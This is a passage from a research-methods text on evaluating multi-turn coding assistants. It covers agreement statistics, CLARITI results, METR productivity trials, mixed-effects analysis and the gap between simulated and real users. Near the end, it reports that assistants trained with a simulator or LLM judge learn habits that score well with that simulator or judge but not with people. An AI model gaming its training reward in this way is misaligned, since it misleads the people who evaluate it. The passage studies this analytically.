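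The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two raters label 200 questions. Both call 110 of them on target and 60 off target. They disagree on the other 30, and each rater calls 15 of those on target. Then $p_o$ is 0.85, $p_e$ is about 0.53, and kappa is 0.68.

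Raters can agree on most questions overall and still disagree about a rare label. Suppose two raters agree that 184 questions are not redundant and 4 are, and disagree on another 12, with each rater calling six of those redundant. They agree 94 percent of the time, but kappa is only 0.37. Of the 16 questions that at least one rater called redundant, they agree on only 4, so a small difference in redundancy between the assistants would mean little. Researchers should publish the counts for each label along with kappa. A language model can label far more questions than people can, but only a comparison with human labels can show whether it favours one assistant.

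### CLARITI and the cost of three questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used several of these measures to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions about vague bug reports. It asks all its questions at the start, a simulated user answers them, and a separate coding agent then writes code to fix the bug.

CLARITI first learned from 3,000 vague reports paired with suitable questions. Reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports then rewarded questions that did not ask for information already in the vague report, differed from one another and from stock questions, asked for something the full report contained, and targeted the kinds of information that mattered most for fixing bugs. The four scores had equal weight, but a set of questions that failed one check got zero and did not go on to the next.

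These rewards depend on the questions alone, not on how the coding session turns out, so this is not multi-turn collaborative training. The researchers did not reward the final outcome because that would have required a complete run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|---|
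| No questions | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| CLARITI, before reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 1.5 | 0.382 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 2.5 | 0.341 |
| CLARITI, trained without the relevance reward | 32.0 | 2.2 | 0.390 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6 | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. It scored 1.2 points higher, but on a test of 250 reports that is a difference of three bugs, far too few to show that CLARITI is better.

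The table only weakly supports Vijayvargiya and colleagues' conclusion that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent, which they base on the version without the answerability reward. That version's answerability score was 0.341, not much below CLARITI's 0.373, yet the agent fixed a third fewer bugs with its questions. GPT-5 nano's questions were about as answerable as that version's, and the agent fixed 29.6 percent of bugs with them. Something else must have differed, perhaps what the questions were about or luck in a training run. The version before reinforcement learning had a higher answerability score than CLARITI but helped very little, perhaps because it asked so few questions.

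GPT-5 played the user throughout and answered from the complete report, so the test left out the work of finding answers and any impatience a person might feel. For one bug, which put unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a reproducible example and the software versions. A person might need fifteen minutes to provide these, but only thirty seconds to answer five yes-or-no questions. The drop from 5.1 questions to 3.0 is encouraging, but a study with programmers has to measure effort directly.

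### What a session costs the programmer

Total time is the most obvious measure of effort, but it should be broken down by activity. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, with activities such as writing code, testing, prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. After they removed recordings with faults, cheating or large mismatches with the developers' own time records, 84 hours remained. A study that uses its own editor can log most of these activities automatically, along with the words the programmer types and the words the assistant displays.

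The number of words an assistant displays matters because reading takes time. Some programmers in a study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted the chat assistant to leave out explanations and show only code. "Words displayed" is a more accurate name for this measure than "words read", because software can't detect whether anyone read a paragraph.

Clarifying questions tend to take time early but save time later. The minutes below are from an invented example in which two programmers both end up with a correct customer function.

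| Activity | Assistant that asks first (minutes) | Assistant that guesses first (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening request | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and answering questions | 4 | 0 |
| Waiting for replies | 2 | 3 |
| Reading and testing code | 6 | 10 |
| Explaining what is wrong | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 21 |

After five minutes, the first programmer has only answered questions, while the second has a function on screen. By the end, the first programmer has saved seven minutes. The time limit therefore has to be long enough to show such a saving, and researchers should use the pilot study to set it.

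Completion times can be misleading unless researchers also measure success. If the second programmer had overlooked the errors and submitted the first version, that session would have been the quickest in the study. A better measure is the share of all sessions with correct code after 10 minutes, 20 minutes and so on. Comparing times only among successful sessions could penalize an assistant that gets weaker programmers through the task, because their slower times would raise its average. The editor used by Mozannar and colleagues saved the programmer's code every 15 seconds. Researchers can run the hidden tests on copies like these afterwards to find when the code first worked and how much longer the programmer took to trust it.

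Agents that work alone for several minutes also make task time harder to measure. In the experiment METR reported in February 2026, developers often did unrelated work while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Researchers can ask programmers to do nothing else during a session, which makes the waiting time clear but the session less like normal work. If they allow other work, they should record active time and elapsed time separately.

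Corrections are messages that tell the assistant to change something it got wrong. Raters have to distinguish them from requests for new improvements, which a programmer may think of after seeing a good first version. Edits the programmer makes by hand also count as effort. Otherwise, an assistant could appear to need few corrections because programmers had given up asking.

Because logs don't show how tiring the work was, programmers should also fill in a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, straight after each session and before they learn whether the code passed. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The researchers should report each rating separately, because answering the assistant's questions could raise mental demand while reducing frustration.

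Some effort can be measured only over several sessions. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* introduces a benchmark of 600 coding sessions in which the same user's requests are repeatedly ambiguous in the same way. It measures success on the first turn and the number of turns to completion, with and without giving the assistant access to the user's earlier sessions. In a study where every session starts fresh, an assistant may ask a programmer about the preferred date format in each of four tasks. This repetition is partly due to the study's design, so researchers should count it separately from redundant questions within a session.

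### Why satisfaction can't stand in for success or speed

Programmers' ratings are easy to collect and useful, since people stop using tools they dislike, but programmers can give higher ratings to a model that speeds them up less. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers rated the CodeLlama-34b models 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and the smaller CodeLlama-7b models 4.2, although they worked faster with the larger ones. Some complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies.

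Programmers also misjudge their own speed. The best-known evidence is METR's trial from early 2025, now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

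The main result came from the times developers reported for each task. Their forecasts for individual tasks also correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6. So they could tell long tasks from short ones and keep a usable record, but they couldn't tell what difference the AI had made. A programmer who uses only one assistant in a study has a similar problem, because they never see how long the same task would have taken with the other.

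METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimates that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for the 47 new developers (from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for that reason. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. A study that compares two assistants largely avoids the problem, because nobody has to give up AI.

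In a separate survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent told METR (2026) that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged both claims to be exaggerated.

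This evidence doesn't show that ratings would favour the wrong assistant in a comparison of two, because the error cancels out if programmers overestimate both by the same amount. Ratings could mislead if the error differs between the assistants. For example, answering an assistant's questions could make a session feel slow even when it saves time, or make programmers feel so involved that they don't notice the delay. Researchers can check for this by asking programmers to estimate how long each session took and comparing the estimates with the recorded times.

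### Understanding the code and changing it later

Two programs can pass the same hidden tests even if one is much harder to maintain. In METR's follow-up, some developers reported that their finished work differed in code quality, documentation or tests depending on whether they could use AI. A study comparing two assistants could miss a similar difference if it ended as soon as the code passed the tests.

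Immediately after a session, programmers can describe from memory what the code does, as they did in the Aporia study. For the customer task, researchers could show them two records and ask what the merged record would contain. Programmers who discussed the phone rule with the assistant may answer correctly more often than those who accepted its guess. The questions should cover what each programmer's own code does, including its mistakes, so that programmers who understand their faulty code still get credit.

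A week or two later, the same programmers could return to change the code, for example to add customers from a phone app with its own rule for phone numbers. They should all work without AI or all use the same neutral assistant, because this stage tests the code and how well they remember it. New hidden tests can check the change, and the old ones can check that nothing else broke.

Each programmer should start from their own final code, even if it failed. Restricting the follow-up to successful sessions would introduce selection bias and leave out the work of repairing mistakes from a bad first session. If the budget allows, a second programmer who has never seen the conversation should make the same change. The original programmer may remember why customers who last ordered before 2021 are missing, but the second programmer will have only the code and any comments the assistant left.

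## Analysing the result and explaining it

Once every session has passed or failed its hidden tests, the main analysis compares programmers by the assistant the software assigned them. Someone in the multi-turn arm who ignored the assistant and wrote all the code by hand still counts in that arm. So does someone who gave up, because the assistant may be the reason they did. The researchers can also compare only the programmers who used the assistant, as long as they label that comparison as weaker evidence.

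The simplest estimate of the effect is the success rate in one arm minus the rate in the other. A statistical model makes the same comparison while adjusting for task difficulty, practice, differences in skill and chance variation between training runs.

### A model of success

Suppose programmer $i$ works on task $j$ in session number $k$, with the assistant from training run $r$. If $p$ is the chance that the final code passes every hidden test, the model is

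$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta M_r + \tau_j + \gamma_k + \delta s_i + u_i + v_r$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success. A 50 percent chance means odds of 1, and a 60 percent chance means odds of 1.5. The model uses the logarithm of the odds because adding effects directly to a probability could push it above 100 percent.

| Term | Meaning | Why the model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Starting level, for a reference task in a first session with the single-turn assistant | The other terms are departures from it |
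| $\beta M_r$ | $M_r$ is 1 for multi-turn runs and 0 for single-turn runs, so $\beta$ is the effect of the training | It is the answer to the main question |
| $\tau_j$ | Difficulty of the task | One arm may draw slightly harder tasks |
| $\gamma_k$ | Place of the session in the order | Programmers improve with practice and get tired |
| $\delta s_i$ | Score on the screening exercise | It accounts for some of the difference in skill |
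| $u_i$ | Anything else particular to the programmer | Four sessions by one person are not four independent results |
| $v_r$ | Anything particular to the training run | Otherwise a lucky run looks like a better recipe |

The terms $u_i$ and $v_r$ are random effects. The model assumes their values come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width.

Programmers seem to differ enough to need their own term in the model. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the autonomy that developers gave coding agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. The screening score $s_i$ is easy to add. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) reports a similar adjustment, using the scores of 66 people on two baseline puzzles that they solved before the five that counted.

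A mixed-effects model can also include programmers with incomplete data, such as someone who loses one of four sessions to a server outage. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of reading code with AI, uses one partly for this reason. Sessions that programmers abandon should be counted as failures, not as missing data.

Researchers disagree about whether to model tasks as fixed or random effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses a logistic model with a fixed term for each of its five tasks, since every participant did all five. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), an experiment with 86 programmers, treats its items as random effects. Fixed terms are fine if the conclusion is only about the study's own sixteen tasks. To generalise to similar tasks, the model also has to let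 the benefit of multi-turn training vary from task to task. Otherwise, a big advantage on two tasks can look like a general one. In a crossover, where each programmer uses both assistants, the model also has to let the benefit vary between programmers.

The estimate of $\beta$ is hard to interpret directly. If multi-turn training multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, it raises a programmer's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, but only from 90 to 93 percent for a programmer who already does well. Researchers should use the fitted model to predict the success rate under each assistant, average over programmers and tasks, and report the difference in percentage points. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested whether language models help beginners with biology problems, used this kind of averaging.

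The researchers also planned for the possibility that the model wouldn't fit. If everyone in one group succeeds, the best-fitting effect is infinitely large, a problem known as separation. In that case, they switched to a penalised regression, which pulls extreme estimates back towards zero.

The small number of training runs is a harder problem. With three runs per arm, the software will sometimes estimate the spread between runs as zero, and $v_r$ then drops out of the model without warning. A crude check is to treat each run as one data point. If the multi-turn runs succeed on 64, 61 and 55 percent of tasks and the single-turn runs on 53, 46 and 51 percent, the averages are 60 and 50, and a t-test on the six numbers gives an interval of 0.7 to 19.3 points around the ten-point difference. Treating the spread between runs as known would give 3.4 to 16.6, which is too narrow for a conclusion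 based on six models.

### Registering the analysis

Most of these choices have more than one defensible answer, so researchers could try several and keep the one that favours their assistant. Registering the analysis publicly before the first session prevents this. It is better to register the whole analysis script, tested on invented data, than a promise to "use a mixed-effects model", which isn't specific enough. The registration should also include the rules for excluding sessions and the fallback for a model that won't fit.

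The registration should name one main outcome and list the secondary ones, such as time, needless questions and mental demand. The researchers who studied assertions made no overall correction for multiple tests, because each of their main questions involved only three statistical models, one each for accuracy, response time and confidence. That is reasonable if readers treat the three outcomes as separate questions.

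A correction is useful when there are more outcomes. Suppose a study has eight secondary outcomes with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018 and 0.030, and four above 0.2. Without a correction, four outcomes would pass the 0.05 threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which the biology study used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/8, the next with 0.05 × 2/8 and so on, and accepts everything up to the last one that passes, which here means three outcomes. Holm's method accepts only the first, because it is stricter and limits the chance of even one false positive. For outcomes that mainly help explain the main result, Benjamini-Hochberg is probably better, because it allows a small share of false findings but misses fewer real ones.

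### When the difference isn't significant

A nonsignificant result can mean that the training makes no useful difference or that the study was too small to tell. To distinguish the two, researchers have to decide beforehand on the smallest benefit worth having.

One way to choose it is to weigh the benefit against its cost. Suppose the multi-turn assistant's questions take programmers two extra minutes per task, and a failed task costs 40 minutes to repair later. Each percentage point of extra success saves 0.4 minutes on average, so the questions pay for themselves at 5 points. With that threshold, a study might end in any of these ways:

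| Estimated benefit (points) | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 to 12 | A worthwhile benefit |
| 7 | 1 to 13 | A benefit, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 2.5 | 1 to 4 | A real benefit that is too small to be worth having |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | No worthwhile benefit |
| 1 | −6 to 8 | Too imprecise to tell |

Both studies with an estimate of 1 are nonsignificant, but only the one with the narrow interval is a reason to stop using the training method.

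A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference has a confidence interval of about 7 points either side of its estimate. If the estimate is zero, the study has ruled out a ten-point benefit but not a five-point one. Ruling out a five-point benefit when the true benefit is zero takes about as many programmers as detecting a true benefit of five points. The null result in the writing study by Suh and colleagues was fairly informative by this standard, because the interval around its 50.6 percent win rate ended at 54.9 percent, which ruled out more than a slight preference.

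### Whether the questions made the difference

Suppose the multi-turn assistant wins by ten points, and its successful sessions contain more questions than its failed ones. This doesn't show that the questions caused the success, because nobody assigned the number of questions at random.

Task difficulty is the most obvious complication. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, its coding agent Claude Code asks users questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports a similar ratio between complex and simple tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87 percent of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67 percent on complex ones.

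In the next example, which uses invented numbers, asking questions raises success by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks.

| Tasks | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 62 of 100 (62%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

Taken together, sessions with questions do 14 points worse, because most of them involve hard tasks.

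Comparing sessions by how many questions the assistant asked can make useless questions look helpful. Suppose questions have no effect, but careful programmers stay in the conversation longer than hasty ones and so receive more of them. The two groups are equally large, and careful programmers succeed 70 percent of the time and hasty ones 40 percent. If 80 percent of the careful programmers' sessions and 20 percent of the hasty ones' contain several questions, sessions with several questions succeed 64 percent of the time and the rest 46 percent.

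Comparing sessions on the same task removes some of the first distortion but none of the second. Adding the number of questions to the main model would make matters worse. Multi-turn training leads assistants to ask more questions, so $\beta$ would no longer include any benefit from them.

A further arm could test the effect of the questions directly by giving programmers the same multi-turn assistant with its questions suppressed. Whenever the assistant asks something, the study software would hold that reply back, answer "Use your best judgement", and show the programmer only what the assistant writes next. Both versions have the same weights, and so the same coding skill, and programmers can still volunteer information in both.

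The single-turn assistant needs the same treatment, since it asks some questions too. The results might look like this:

| Success rate (%) | Questions shown | Questions suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn assistant | 60 | 53 |
| Single-turn assistant | 50 | 49 |

The multi-turn assistant leads by 10 points with questions and by 4 without them. About 6 points of its lead therefore depend on questions reaching the programmer, and the other 4 must come from something else, such as remembering what the programmer said earlier. Confirming this split would require many programmers, because detecting even the multi-turn assistant's seven-point drop takes about twice as many per arm as detecting a ten-point difference.

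Because the multi-turn assistant was trained to work with answers to its questions, the drop could overstate the value of those questions. Researchers can partly avoid this by suppressing only the first question in a random half of the sessions where the assistant asks one. The two halves are alike up to that question, including in difficulty, and the assistant can ask again later. This comparison measures the value of one question, which is less interesting but much easier to interpret.

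### Repeating the study with simulated programmers

Researchers can run the same comparison with simulated programmers to learn whether simulation would have predicted the result. Each simulated programmer gets the same briefing as the people did, starts from the same request and works under the same limits. It also needs to be able to run the code and see the output, as people could. Sixteen tasks, six models and twenty repetitions would give 1,920 sessions, which researchers can grade with the same hidden tests.

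At least one of the simulators should be new to both assistants. Researchers should also compare how often people and simulated programmers mention a hidden requirement without being asked, because the timing of requirements can change which assistant does best. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions with five language models and a simulated version of the original user. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on something that came up during the work, and fourth on the 23 tasks where at least one did.

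Whether the two studies disagree depends on how much their results differ, not on whether one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose the multi-turn assistant leads by 12 points with simulated programmers (interval 9 to 15) and by 4 with real ones (−3 to 11). The leads differ by 8 points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 15.6, so the simulation probably exaggerated the benefit, but perhaps by very little.

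In the next table, "no benefit" means that the interval rules out the smallest benefit worth having. A study too imprecise to show whether there is such a benefit doesn't belong in any row.

| Simulated programmers | Real programmers | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Benefit | The assistant learned something that works outside its training conversations | Whether the two benefits are similar in size |
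| Benefit | No benefit | The assistant learned habits that suit the simulator, or simulated programmers are too easy to work with | Results with other simulators, and how many questions people left unanswered |
| No benefit | Benefit | The simulated programmers lack some behaviour that makes the training useful, such as forgetting to mention a requirement | When each requirement comes up |
| No benefit | No benefit | The training changed little that matters on these tasks | Whether the two assistants behave differently at all |

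### Assistants that suit only their own simulator

In their writing study, Suh and colleagues found a benefit that appeared in simulation but not with people. Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's judged score by 20 points (from 68.5 to 88.5) when it talked to that simulator, but by only 12 points (from 60.9 to 72.9) when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator.

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator seems to have learned habits that work less well with anyone else. Its smaller gain with the fine-tuned simulator is not fully explained by points being harder to earn there, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator and 20.2 with the role-playing one.

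Such habits may be more harmful in long conversations. Suh and colleagues compared two of their assistants turn by turn, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one with a role-playing simulator that started from real opening messages. The gap between the assistants widened in later turns when the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, but stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator did. A simulated test that stops after two exchanges could therefore miss most of the problem.

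Results from a second simulator would still have been too optimistic. The assistant's 12-point gain was substantial, but people showed no detectable preference for it over the untrained one. The discrepancy may be partly because people were writing documents, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects. The language models that scored the conversations may explain more of it.

### How simulated users differ from people

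Zhou, Sun and colleagues directly measured the difference between simulated and real users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026). They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

Each simulator got a score from 0 to 100 for its overall resemblance to people. The score is the average of six parts, which cover communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. For a behaviour with rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the similarity is

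$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, so its similarity to people on politeness is about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

The simulators tended to be easier for the agent to help than people were. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's. In one example, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8 percent of the time.

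Fine-tuning did not solve the problem here. The four simulators fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following detailed roles. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their own simulator using the recipe for one of these models, UserLM-8B, so their simulator might have the same trouble.

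Asking a model to act more realistically didn't help much either. For 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human rate of 6 percent. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The people were also playing a role, and a language model removed human sessions that it classified as poorly acted. In a check of 51 sessions, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If it tended to remove sessions with terse or awkward people, the real gap is larger than the published one. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to coding.

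Kim and colleagues' results suggest that similar problems occur in coding. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with two versions of a coding agent, one instructed to avoid actions the real user had objected to and the other instructed to repeat them. With a good user simulator, the first agent should score higher on a measure that combines finished work with the number of messages the user had to send. It won 66.3 percent of comparisons with Kim and colleagues' own simulator, but only 50.6 percent, no better than chance, with the simulated impatient senior developer from *SWE-INTERACT*.

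A third simulator had only a list of the user's goals. In 77.5 percent of replays, it asked for something earlier than the real user had, often by stating all its goals in the first few messages. An assistant that is good at finding hidden requirements can't show that skill when the user states them at the start, so a simulation could show no benefit when real programmers would notice one.

Kim and colleagues also had 16 people judge simulations of themselves. Each participant supplied a real session with a coding agent and read replays in which a simulated version of them worked with three agents for up to three turns each. They marked 49 percent of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38 percent as partly like them and 13 percent as unlike them. Five said their simulated selves were wordier or more formal than they were, and three said their simulated selves kept insisting on something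 they would have let go.

That is a good result for a simulator built from one recorded session, but it mostly concerns how the replies read. A simulated message can sound exactly like the user and still mention the wrong requirement. A better test is whether simulations lead to the same conclusions as real use, and there is little evidence on that. The replays' ranking of five models matched one based on real users' sessions more closely than the *SWE-Together* ranking did, but with so few models, the difference was a single pair.

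### Judges that are too generous

Many simulated studies also use a language model to rate the assistant, which adds another source of error. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations with those of the people who had taken part. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 levels higher on average than people did on a three-level question about whether it seemed human, where the largest possible difference was 2. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 levels on a five-level question. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

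A judge biases the comparison if it inflates one assistant's ratings more than the other's. For example, it might add half a point to the single-turn assistant's ratings and a point and a half to the multi-turn assistant's, perhaps because it favours long replies, a known bias in such judges. Inflating both equally would leave the difference between them unchanged. High overall agreement between the judge and people doesn't rule out this bias, so researchers can have both rate the same sample of sessions from each arm, then check whether the judge's error differs between the arms.

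An assistant can also learn to score well with the particular judge that rewarded it. Suh and colleagues therefore used three other models as judges for their WildBench tests. But the scores from their simulated conversations appear to come from the two judges that provided the training reward, so some of the 12-point gain with the fine-tuned simulator may reflect those judges' preferences.

Hidden tests avoid these biases, but automatic checks can have faults too. τ-bench marks a task as successful only if the final database matches the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 70.6 percent successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the tasks have known errors, but a customer can also believe a booking is right when it isn't.

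### Training on real sessions after simulated ones

Training with simulated programmers may still be of some use even if the assistant does well with them and badly with real ones. In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that watch a developer work and predict what the developer wants to do next. They recorded 1,246 developers in their code editors for three days and used a language model to generate a matching simulated record for each real one.

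The simulated developers were too orderly. They mostly edited and moved between files, at a steady pace of about one action per second. Real developers worked in quick bursts with long pauses, and about 40 percent of their recorded actions were cursor movements or text selections. One developer fixing a login crash opened two irrelevant files and undid an edit before finding the solution.

Li and colleagues then trained three small models on the simulated records, the real ones, or both in turn. The table shows how often each model's first prediction matched what the developer wanted when tested on real records left out of its training.

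| Training | Qwen-3-8B (%) | GLM-4-9B (%) | LLaMA-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| Simulated records | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.32 |
| Real records | 5.84 | 4.93 | 3.76 |
| Simulated, then real records | 7.63 | 6.52 | 5.21 |

Training on simulated records alone made every model slightly worse, but it helped when training on real records followed. The differences are small in absolute terms. On a test set of about 760 examples, the fall from 2.53 to 1.97 percent is roughly four predictions, and the rise from 5.84 to 7.63 percent is about fourteen. The models that learned from both kinds of record also had more training, which could explain some of their advantage. These models predicted intentions from editor activity, without any conversation.

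If the assistant disappoints real programmers, researchers could use the study's recorded sessions to fine-tune the simulator or, with the programmers' consent, to train the assistant further. A study large enough to detect a ten-point difference produces more than 1,200 sessions. After either step, the researchers would need new programmers and new tasks for the next comparison.
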